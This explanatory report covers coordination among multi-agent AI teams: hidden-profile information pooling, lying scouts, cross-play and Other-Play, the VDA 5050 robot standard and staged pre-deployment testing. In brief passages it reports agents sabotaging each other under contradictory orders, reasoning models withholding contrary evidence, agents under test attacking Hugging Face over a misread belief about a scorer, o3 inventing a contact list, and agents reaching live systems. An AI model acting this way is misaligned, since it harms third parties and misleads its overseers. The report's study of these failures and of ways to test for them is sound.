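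A tester can find out how much of the second loss is due to missing information by supplying the information and running the team again. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) did this with agents that had to adapt their code to a change made elsewhere. Without the relevant fact, strong and weak models alike scored 0.00. With a plan that contained it, the strongest models scored 1.00 and a small model scored 0.60, mostly because it made mistakes in carrying out the plan. Better models would therefore have helped only when the agents had the fact.

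The clinic allows a similar comparison, because some patients gave all the urgent facts in one call while others spread them over several. A team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 4 points below its coordinator when the facts came in one call and 36 points below when they came in several, so most of its loss came from missing information. Opus 5's team scored 12 points below its coordinator in the first case and 14 in the second. It usually had the facts but didn't act on them, which explains why a firmer booking rule worked so well.

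Contradictory orders lower $V^*$ itself. The server program can be written in only one of the three languages, so the agents can fulfil at most one of the three orders, however skilled they are. A test that counts fulfilled orders would reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent that locks the others out fulfils one order, while three agents that stop and ask a person fulfil none. The tester should check whether the server keeps working, whether the agents leave each other's access alone, and whether they report the contradiction to someone with the authority to resolve it.

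A useful control would be to give all three agents the same language and change nothing else. If they still sabotaged each other, they would lack the skill to share a task. If the sabotage stopped, the contradictory instructions would be the more likely cause, and the remedy would be to check for such conflicts before the agents start.

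## Groups of language-model agents that fail to pool what each one knows

Agents that have the same goal and can message each other freely may still choose wrongly because those that hold the decisive facts don't pass them on. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden-profile task*. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold alone.

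### Three facts against four

Suppose four agents must choose between two repairs for a failing pump. All four know the same three facts in favour of repair B, such as its lower price. Four other facts favour repair A, but each agent knows only a different one of them, for instance from its own sensor or maintenance log. If all seven facts carry equal weight, A is the better choice by four to three. But each agent knows three facts for B and only one for A, so if they vote without discussion, all four choose B.

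Discussion changes this result only if the agents share nearly all of their private facts. If only two agents share theirs, no agent counts a majority for A. If three do, the silent agent counts four to three for A, but the other three each count a tie.

The shared facts are also more likely to come up, because any of the four agents can mention them. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 1/2, independently of the others, a given shared fact has a 94 percent chance of coming up ($1 - 0.5^4$), compared with 50 percent for a given private fact. The chance that all four private facts come up is only 6 percent ($0.5^4$). Human groups show the same bias. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite an analysis of many hidden-profile studies in which people discussed shared facts much more than private ones.

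### How groups of language models score

In August 2026, Anthropic reported hidden-profile tests in which groups of four agents, none of which had all the facts, chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted an episode as a success when most of the group voted for the right option. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 percent of the time. Groups running other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

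Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Across the benchmark, agents chose correctly after discussion 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts.

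Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of four people. Discussion raised the share of people who chose correctly from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent among people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1 agents, discussion raised the share from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when they had all the facts. Both kinds of group failed to pool some of what their members knew, but the agents fell further short of their result with all the facts.

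It is unclear how much of the problem better models will solve. Anthropic found that group scores rose with the model's general ability, although only Mythos 5 scored well. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group did. They also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably made it harder to bring out private facts.

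### Where the information gets lost

An agent may never share what it knows, the others may hear it and not use it, or an agent with the right answer may give in to the majority.

In HiddenBench, groups failed mainly because agents did not share what they knew. Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message on 18 tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent with Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The starting figures seem unusually low, since GPT-4.1 scored 32 percent on the 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55 percent on the full benchmark. The improvement is still large compared with those higher scores.

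Longer discussions didn't reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 23 percent with 15 rounds of messages and fell to 13 percent with 20. Asking the agents to share all their information raised accuracy to 47 percent, which means they still left many facts unshared.

An agent may also fail to find the relevant fact in its own files. *TeamGym* (2026) separates this from poor communication by testing the same problem in three setups: one agent gets all the decisive facts, a team gets them divided among its members, or the members have to find them in longer documents. The drop in performance from the single agent to the team that is given the facts measures the loss from poor communication. Any further drop when the members have to search measures the loss from poor retrieval.

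Agents can also fail to use the information they receive. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) cites the Silo-Bench benchmark, in which agents sometimes exchanged enough information but didn't combine it into a correct answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the shared evidence was sufficient, and how often teams with sufficient evidence answered correctly. A team's accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates. For example, a team that pools enough evidence 60 percent of the time and answers correctly in half of those cases will be right about 30 percent of the time.

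GPT-4o-mini pooled enough evidence more often than the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models made better use of the evidence they had, but tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that contradicted it. GPT-4o-mini therefore gained more from discussion, despite being the weaker model.

Pressure to conform can make a group discard a correct answer that one of its agents has already found. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator had initially opposed it. When one agent appeared to have authority, others followed its position and overrode plans that complied with the relevant standards.

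### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of this pressure. It tracks what each agent states in public and what it answers in a separate query that promises privacy. The model has three main quantities:

- $c$ is the withholding rate, the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- $a$ is the probability that an agent that does so also adopts this answer in private.
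- $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents that encounter dissent switch from a wrong answer to the right one.

Suppose almost every agent is wrong. The few that are right can persuade others only when they speak up, so they gain support at rate $(1-c)\gamma$. They lose support at rate $ca$, as some of them adopt the answer they stated under pressure. The correct minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

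$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical rate $c^*$ is about 0.55. The right answer can therefore spread if agents hide their disagreement half the time, but it dies out if they hide it 60 percent of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine language models. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, while telling them to value cohesion increased it. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion helped. This pattern held on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third. Switching off reasoning made agents less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and discussion then helped more.

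A follow-up experiment gives firmer evidence about the cause. Forcing agents to always withhold nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them to never withhold increased the gain for only one of four language models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. The model of team discussion leaves out the facts themselves, and it underestimated how often teams recovered after a hidden clue was revealed. An agent's private answer is also an output, so it doesn't prove what the agent "believes".

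### Four scouts, one of which lies

The pump example suggests that agents should trust each other more, but Anthropic also tested a case in which too much trust is the problem. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripted programs, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

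As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while accuracy with the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the results of trusting every report and those of detecting every lie.

Making agents more sceptical would help against the lying scout but make hidden profiles harder to solve. Suppose an agent accepts any single-source claim with probability $t$. To get the right count in the pump example, it must accept a private fact from each of its three colleagues, which happens with probability $t^3$. It rejects a single lie with probability $1-t$. Lowering $t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the share of lies it rejects from 10 to 50 percent, but cuts its chance of getting the right count from 73 to 13 percent.

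*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found the same trade-off in teams that knew which member was the expert. The teams compromised between members' views instead of deferring to the expert, and underperformed by 6.3 to 41.1 percent. Compromising also made them more robust against members that deliberately gave misleading input.

Anthropic argues that trust should depend on the source and the situation, just as a court discounts testimony from interested parties but protects a lone witness. An agent that doubts contradicted claims but accepts unconfirmed ones would do well in both cases, because other scouts contradict the liar's reports and nobody contradicts the private facts about the pump. It would still believe a lie about something that only the liar can observe.

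### The Flag Game

Agents can also spread a false belief without any of them lying. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that a few agents had misread a research paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would disqualify certain solutions. The scorer didn't check for this, but the claim spread through the agents' message board and helped motivate the attack.

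In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) cite this incident as a reason to run controlled studies of how beliefs spread. Their experiment, from Harvard and NTT Research, hides one of 28 national flags made of stripes and triangles. Each agent sees a random crop covering a sixteenth of the image and has to name the country. Some crops are enough to identify the flag, but others are misleading. A red-and-white piece of Yemen's flag, for example, also fits Austria's.

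The agents then communicate in one of three ways. In the *pairwise* version, a program repeatedly picks one agent to speak and another to listen, and the listener remembers the last eight messages. In the *broadcast* version, every agent gets all the others' current answers. In the *manager* version, an agent without a crop reads everyone's reports and decides.

Pavlova and Tanaka varied the size of pairwise groups running GPT-4o from 4 to 128 agents. The average share of agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how the games ended, with ranges for stricter and looser definitions of consensus. It leaves out games in which the answers were too scattered to form two camps.

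| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

A larger group is more likely to include convincing evidence for the right country, but also for a wrong one. Suppose 20 percent of crops point firmly to the right country and 2 percent point firmly to a wrong one. A group of four agents has a 59 percent chance of including the right evidence and an 8 percent chance of including misleading evidence. With 16 agents, these chances are 97 and 28 percent. With 128 agents, the group is almost certain to include the right evidence, but it also has a 92 percent chance of including misleading evidence. Agents with firm evidence rarely change their answer, so those on each side keep persuading the undecided.

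This explains the splits better than it explains the peak at 16. Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge that in their mathematical model, more evidence does not by itself make average accuracy fall. The model produced a peak only when they gave it the evidence measured in each game, and that peak was at 32 agents. They ran about 40 games at each group size, so the fall in correct consensus between 16 and 128 agents is roughly five games. That is too little evidence for an operator to treat 16 as a general limit. The change from wrong consensus to splits is much clearer, and an operator who sees a split at least knows that something is unresolved.

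The best level of trust also depended on how agents communicated. In broadcast groups of eight, stronger instructions to rely on the others' answers raised accuracy from 54 to 81 percent. In pairwise groups, accuracy was highest when agents were told to give others' messages somewhat more weight than their own crop, and fell when they were told to give those messages even more weight. An agent in a pairwise group hears from only a few others, so each one that is wrong has more influence on it.

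### Disclosure, sources and a single collector

The best-supported remedy is to make agents disclose facts before they vote. Li and colleagues tested a procedure with two rounds of discussion. In each round, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. On the 18 tasks with low starting scores, accuracy reached 73 to 80 percent with three models. An agent in the evacuation task has only eight facts and can state up to four in two rounds, but a maintenance agent with a month of sensor logs has to judge which facts matter and may leave out the decisive one.

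Babu and colleagues instead used a controller that directs the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller then checks for disagreement, repetition and early consensus without new evidence, and may respond by challenging the leading answer or asking the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. With simple fixed rules, the controller averaged 83 percent accuracy on HiddenBench with 12 models, compared with 26 percent when agents took turns.

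That comparison is not exact. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, so they probably cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, while the figures for taking turns cover all 65. The method also tries every possible intervention before choosing one, which takes extra computing. Babu and colleagues found that removing the option of calling on quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any other intervention, which fits the evidence that silence is the main problem.

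Assigning one agent to disagree is less reliable. In tests by Li and colleagues on three tasks, a single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89 to 31 percent.

Recording the source of each claim addresses a different weakness. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) warns that groups can accept unsupported claims or evidence that isn't independent. If four agents each repeat the three facts for repair B, the discussion contains twelve statements but only three facts. A record of who observed what, and when, makes the repetition obvious. It also lets agents trace contradictions to whoever made the reports and learn which scout to distrust. None of these experiments measured the effect of such records separately, so the case for keeping them rests mainly on this reasoning.

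Giving all the evidence to one agent works well if that agent receives the facts themselves, but much less well if it receives only what the others choose to report. Li and colleagues added a secretary that summarised the discussion after each round, and accuracy reached only 24 percent with GPT-4.1 and 71 percent with Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the Flag Game, managers that read reports but had no crop of the flag themselves were right 48 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 57 percent with GPT-5.4. Giving one agent all the facts may also be impossible if the data are confidential, too large or out of date by the time they arrive.

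### A test with a planted fact

A tester can use a plant's own records to build tasks like the pump example, each with a known right answer, and compare the team with a single agent that has all the facts. The log should show when each agent shared the facts that only it had. Asking every agent for a private answer after each round would also show whether an agent missed the evidence or went along with the majority.

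The tester should vary which agent holds the decisive fact. In one eight-agent Flag Game, Pavlova and Tanaka gave a single agent a crop that settled the answer. Accuracy rose by 13 to 75 points depending on which agent received it, even among agents whose original crops had been equally useless. The main difference was how soon an agent's messages could reach the rest of the group. These were single games, but they show how a team could pass a test because the agent with the decisive fact happened to speak early.

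The same tests should include a lone honest witness and a lone liar. A new instruction about trust should go into use only if the team still believes the witness and rejects the liar.

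## Agents paired with partners they were not trained with

Two agents can have the same facts and still fail to coordinate if they follow different rules for acting on them. This can happen when an operator adds robots from a second manufacturer to a floor, or when two companies' language-model agents have to work together.

### Two teams that learned opposite rules

Suppose two makers each train a pair of robots for the single-lane aisle. A pair scores 1 when one robot passes, −10 when the robots collide and 0 when both wait. Team 1 has learned to let the northbound robot go first, and team 2 has learned to let the southbound robot go first. The table shows the score for every pairing.

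| | Southbound robot from team 1 | Southbound robot from team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound robot from team 1** | 1 | −10 |
| **Northbound robot from team 2** | 0 | 1 |

*Self-play* means testing an agent with the partners it trained with, and *cross-play* means testing it with partners that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams $\pi$ and $\rho$ as the average of the two mixed pairs:

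$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, and the subscripts give each agent's role, such as northbound or southbound. Both teams score a perfect 1 in self-play, but their cross-play score is (−10 + 0)/2, or −5. So a high self-play score is little evidence of how an agent will do in a mixed team.

A few robots from the other team can cancel the benefit of having a rule. If a share $f$ of the robots comes from team 2 and robots meet at random, the average score is $1 - 12f(1-f)$. An even mix scores −2, and a fleet with one robot in ten from the other team scores slightly below zero. Neither maker would find this problem in its own tests, just as the vendors of conflicting network controllers would not.

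### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, describe the general problem of working with unfamiliar teammates without coordinating beforehand. In slides with the same title, Stone (2010) contrasts this with ordinary teams, which practise together, share a protocol or agree on rules before the game (a "locker room agreement"). An agent in an ad hoc team has none of these, and other people may have programmed its teammates.

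Such an agent can often learn about its partners as it works. At the aisle, a robot could wait during its first few encounters, see that southbound robots always go first, and adopt that rule.

*Zero-shot coordination* rules out this learning period. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine designers who build agents independently and can agree on a training method but not on a strategy. Their agents must then work together at the first encounter. This problem is narrower than ad hoc teamwork, because each designer can assume that the others used the same method.

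### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. But agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one, and if each chooses among the nine at random, they earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, so strangers do best by choosing it.

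Other-Play changes self-play so that agents learn to make this choice:

1. The designer lists the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not.
2. At the start of each training game, a program gives each agent its own random relabelling. What one agent knows as lever 3 may be lever 7 to its partner.
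3. The agents play, and training reinforces the actions that earned a reward, as in ordinary self-play.
4. A habit such as "choose lever 3" now usually fails, so the agents drop it. Choosing the tenth lever always works, because no relabelling moves it.

If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, self-play looks for the policies that maximise $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, while Other-Play maximises the average over all relabellings of the partner:

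$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\big)$$

If the two ends of the aisle are interchangeable, swapping north and south is a symmetry. "Northbound first" then averages −2 in training, the same as the evenly mixed fleet, so Other-Play discards it. The best remaining policy is to go with probability 1/12, which scores only 0.08. Other-Play avoids collisions between mixed teams, but it can't create a right of way where nothing distinguishes the two robots. If one end opened onto a loading dock, and letting robots leave the dock first scored slightly higher than the reverse, both teams would learn that rule.

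### Hanabi scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try together to play each colour's cards in order. The maximum score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play relabels them at random.

The baseline was SAD, then the leading reinforcement learning method for training Hanabi agents. Some versions also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs, and paired them with each other.

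| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, the plain SAD agents misread each other. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

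Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores while barely lowering self-play scores. But the prediction task alone improved cross-play even more, so relabelling isn't the only way to make agents less dependent on private codes. Relabelling also doesn't remove every code. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled.

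Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best agent from the combined method and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. Cross-play between such similar agents can therefore greatly overestimate how well an agent will play with people.

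### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied human partners in a game based on Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have to keep out of each other's way while they prepare and serve as many soups as they can. In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, neither cook moves if both try to enter the same cell, which is a milder form of the aisle problem.

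Carroll and colleagues built a simple model of human play from examples. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to what the person was doing.

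Training an agent with varied partners doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate well with a new one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a pool of different partners but ignored the fact that another player was making tomato soup. It added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the most rewarding recipes, and none had simply preferred tomatoes.

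A better choice of training partners can help. In a user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with a method called CoMeDi scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner did. But the comparison covered only one kitchen layout, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### Newer tests of Other-Play

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find. A designer can easily tell that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but symmetries are harder to identify in a warehouse with one-way aisles, charging points and different kinds of robot. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discovered useful relabellings themselves and learned policies that worked well in cross-play.

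Most researchers measure cross-play between agents that come from one program and differ only in their random seeds, but two companies would each write their own program. To imitate this, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of an Other-Play program by varying details such as the network design and learning schedule. They trained eight agents with each version to play Yokai, another cooperative game.

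Eleven versions of Other-Play did well enough in self-play to be compared. In cross-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within chance. This is encouraging for companies that agree to use Other-Play, but the test didn't cover companies that use different methods, and one research team wrote all the versions. The test also left out the half of the versions that performed poorly, and a real partner might still deploy one of those.

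### Language models with half a maze each

Language-model agents can try to agree on a rule when they meet. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 models do this in mazes of six by six cells. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could write freely for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

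The main score is the share of the route that the pair completed. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the pair's last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, the score is $(a-b)/a$. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair whose last valid position is farther from the goal than the start scores below zero.

Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, first with the complete map and then with both half-maps. About half the models solved almost every maze with the complete map. Around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, so combining the maps was hard for them even without a partner. When each model worked with a copy of itself, each holding one half-map, nearly all did significantly worse than alone. The drop was especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model's answers.

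Two copies of the same model can use different conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The agents didn't notice the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better when paired with a copy of itself than with the other. A strong model paired with a weak one also did worse than two strong models, even though the strong model could veto every bad move.

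Results also depended on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 began by defining a coordinate system, confirming the starting position and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini began, it explained only what the symbols meant, and o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time.

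A single opening message from o3 often improved the results of two weaker agents that then continued alone. Bringing in o3 later helped less, probably because the agents had already settled into a poor way of communicating. An operator with a limited budget might therefore use its strongest model at the start of a conversation instead of saving it for when problems arise.

### Newer models, and what to put in a message

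Newer models still have this problem. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4-nano on similar mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85 percent of the mazes when it had the full map, but success was close to zero when agents with half-maps passed their complete answers to each other. The agents had only a few rounds of messages and the score gave no credit for part of a route, so the result doesn't mean that pairs have become worse since 2025.

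Shi and colleagues then tested much shorter messages. If an agent names only its preferred action, its partner may not learn how unsure it is. Suppose agent A's evidence makes "go" 70 percent likely to be right. Agent B's evidence either raises this to 85 percent or lowers it to 55 percent, but B replies "go" in both cases. If B instead reports 55 percent, A can combine this with another fact it knows, which may lower the figure to 45 percent and change the decision to "wait". In a simple mathematical version of this exchange, agents that named only actions settled on the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

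Probabilities help only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that actions given a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. In the maze, three of the four models did no better by stating their own probabilities than by naming a move. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities before passing them on, and success after four rounds at least doubled.

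Part of that gain came from the test's route, which always ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even chance of down or right worked about as well as the trained correction. With GPT-5, the trained correction worked slightly better. The results support sending calibrated probabilities, but the gain may not be as large on other tasks.

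### What robots from different makers exchange

Robot makers can avoid some of this uncertainty by standardizing the messages in advance. Car makers often run mobile robots from many suppliers, and Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* explains that one supplier's control system could not previously direct another's robots. The German industry standard VDA 5050 addresses this problem. Its current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), specifies the messages between each robot and a central program called the fleet control.

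The fleet control sends orders that describe a route as a series of points and connections. Each robot reports its position, progress, load and errors. Robots that choose their own paths must also report their planned path and their estimated arrival times at nearby points. A related format from VDMA, the mechanical engineering association that helps develop VDA 5050, lets an operator transfer route layouts from one supplier's system to another's.

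Version 3.0 also introduces zones with rules. An operator could make the single-lane aisle a "release" zone, which works as follows:

1. Each robot asks the fleet control for access before it reaches the aisle.
2. The fleet control grants one request and puts the other in a queue. It can set a time at which the permission expires.
3. The robot with permission drives through and continues to report that it holds the permission until it has left.
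4. The fleet control then grants the other robot's request.

A robot that gets no answer in time must stay out. Lost messages are therefore much less dangerous than in the earlier example, where a robot took silence to mean that the aisle was free. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the permissions is lost and both robots then wait, the average score is $1-\varepsilon$, compared with $1-11\varepsilon$ under the earlier rule. With one message in twelve lost, that is 0.92 instead of 0.08.

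### What the standard leaves open

The VDA 5050 standard doesn't specify which robot should go first in an aisle. It requires the fleet control to detect and resolve deadlocks, but does not cover methods for doing this or for routing, prioritisation and congestion. Four robots waiting in a circle could all follow the message rules and remain stuck if the fleet control handles the deadlock badly. The standard defines a "priority" zone, but this only encourages robots to plan routes through an area and gives no robot the right of way.

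The standard covers only part of what a robot plans to do. A planned path shows where a robot is going, but not whether it will wait, reverse or drive round if another robot gets in its way. Each robot sets how far ahead its reported path extends. The standard also has no messages between robots, so the fleet control has to detect when two paths conflict.

Support for zones is optional, and each robot reports which types it can handle. If a robot can't handle release zones, the fleet control could approve its route only as far as the aisle entrance. A robot that loses its connection continues to the last approved point, so the fleet control has to keep the route clear up to that point.

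There is little evidence yet of how well version 3.0 works on a busy floor. The press release from VDA (2026) reports no results from a mixed fleet, and quotes a VDMA representative as "very keen to see how it proves itself" in use. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which oversees the standard's development, notes that new robots still need onboarding. A common interface lets an operator direct a mixed fleet, but to learn how mixing makers affects performance, the operator would have to compare waiting times, jams and completed tasks with those of a single-maker fleet.

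### A common protocol or agents that adapt

A common protocol works from the first encounter, and engineers can read its rules and check each robot against them. At the aisle, robots from any two makers that use it get the full score of 1, as long as the messages arrive and the fleet control chooses one of the robots. Practice with other partners can't guarantee this score for two robots that have never met and can't communicate.

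Davidson and colleagues object to relying on fixed protocols for language-model agents because nobody can write one in advance for every situation or force other companies' agents to follow it. The second objection is weak inside a warehouse, where the operator can refuse to buy robots that don't support the standard, but much stronger for agents that meet on a public road or act for different companies. People also cause problems for protocols, because a worker won't send a request before stepping into the aisle.

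Adaptation can handle these cases, but it takes time and can go wrong if both sides adapt at once. Suppose a northbound robot from team 1 meets a southbound robot from team 2, and both go and collide. Each learns that the other goes, so both wait at the next encounter. Each then learns that the other waits, so both go at the following encounter and collide again. The robots can escape this cycle if one keeps its rule while the other changes, or if they change at random moments, but they may collide several times first.

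The stronger case is for using a protocol wherever a mistake is dangerous or there is no time to talk, and letting agents adapt to everything the protocol leaves open. A robot could obey the fleet control at the aisle and still learn that one maker's robots brake late or that workers cross at a certain corner. Language-model agents can similarly agree on a protocol at the start, as o3 did when it defined the coordinates in its first message.

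## Testing a team before it goes live

An operator needs evidence that agents work as a team before they control real machines, money or code, whether they follow a common protocol or adapt to each other. Each test in the earlier cases targets one kind of failure. A full programme runs these tests in order, starting with cheap and harmless ones to find the obvious problems.

### Seven stages

The table sets out such a programme, with a failure that each stage can catch and one that it will probably miss.

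| Stage | What happens | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agents | Each agent works alone | A robot that brakes too late | Two robots that both wait at a free aisle |
| 2. Pairs and mixed partners | Agents work with partners from other versions or makers (cross-play) | Opposite rules about who goes first | Four robots waiting in a circle |
| 3. Whole team in simulation | All the agents share an artificial environment | Deadlock, or orders that swing more every week | Jams caused by something the simulator leaves out |
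| 4. Replay of logged operations | The simulator feeds the team past orders and breakdowns | Trouble with a real rush-hour mix of jobs | Events that never occurred in the records |
| 5. Fault injection | Testers delay messages, stop agents or corrupt data | A robot that takes silence as permission to go | A fault that nobody thought of injecting |
| 6. Shadow running | The team receives live data, but the old system stays in control | Decisions that arrive too late to be useful | A jam that the team's own decisions would cause |
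| 7. Limited release | The team controls a small part of the operation | Workers who ignore or misunderstand the agents | An overload that appears only at full size |

This order resembles the advice from the Gradient Institute in Australia. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe four stages: simple simulations, an isolated sandbox with realistic constraints, a small pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If results from two stages disagree, they advise investigating before going further. For example, if robots never jam in the simulation but jam twice a day in the sandbox, the simulation is inaccurate in some way, so its other results are doubtful too.

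A team may also have to repeat stages it has passed. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. An operator that updates one agent should therefore test it with its partners again, even if they haven't changed.

### Making the tests realistic

A simulation has to include more than the agents. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues also list the environment, shared infrastructure such as message systems and databases, and controls such as access limits. For robots on a floor, the simulation should include turning and braking times, as SMART does. The agents should have the same instructions and tools as in real use. It also helps to rerun the simulation with the instructions reworded but their meaning unchanged. If the results change a lot, a pass with one wording is weak evidence.

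Some failures take days to develop. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A test lasting a few minutes might have caught the invention, but it could not have shown the four-day search that followed.

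In 2026, agents under test reached live systems (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). A test site therefore needs to be isolated from outside networks and real accounts.

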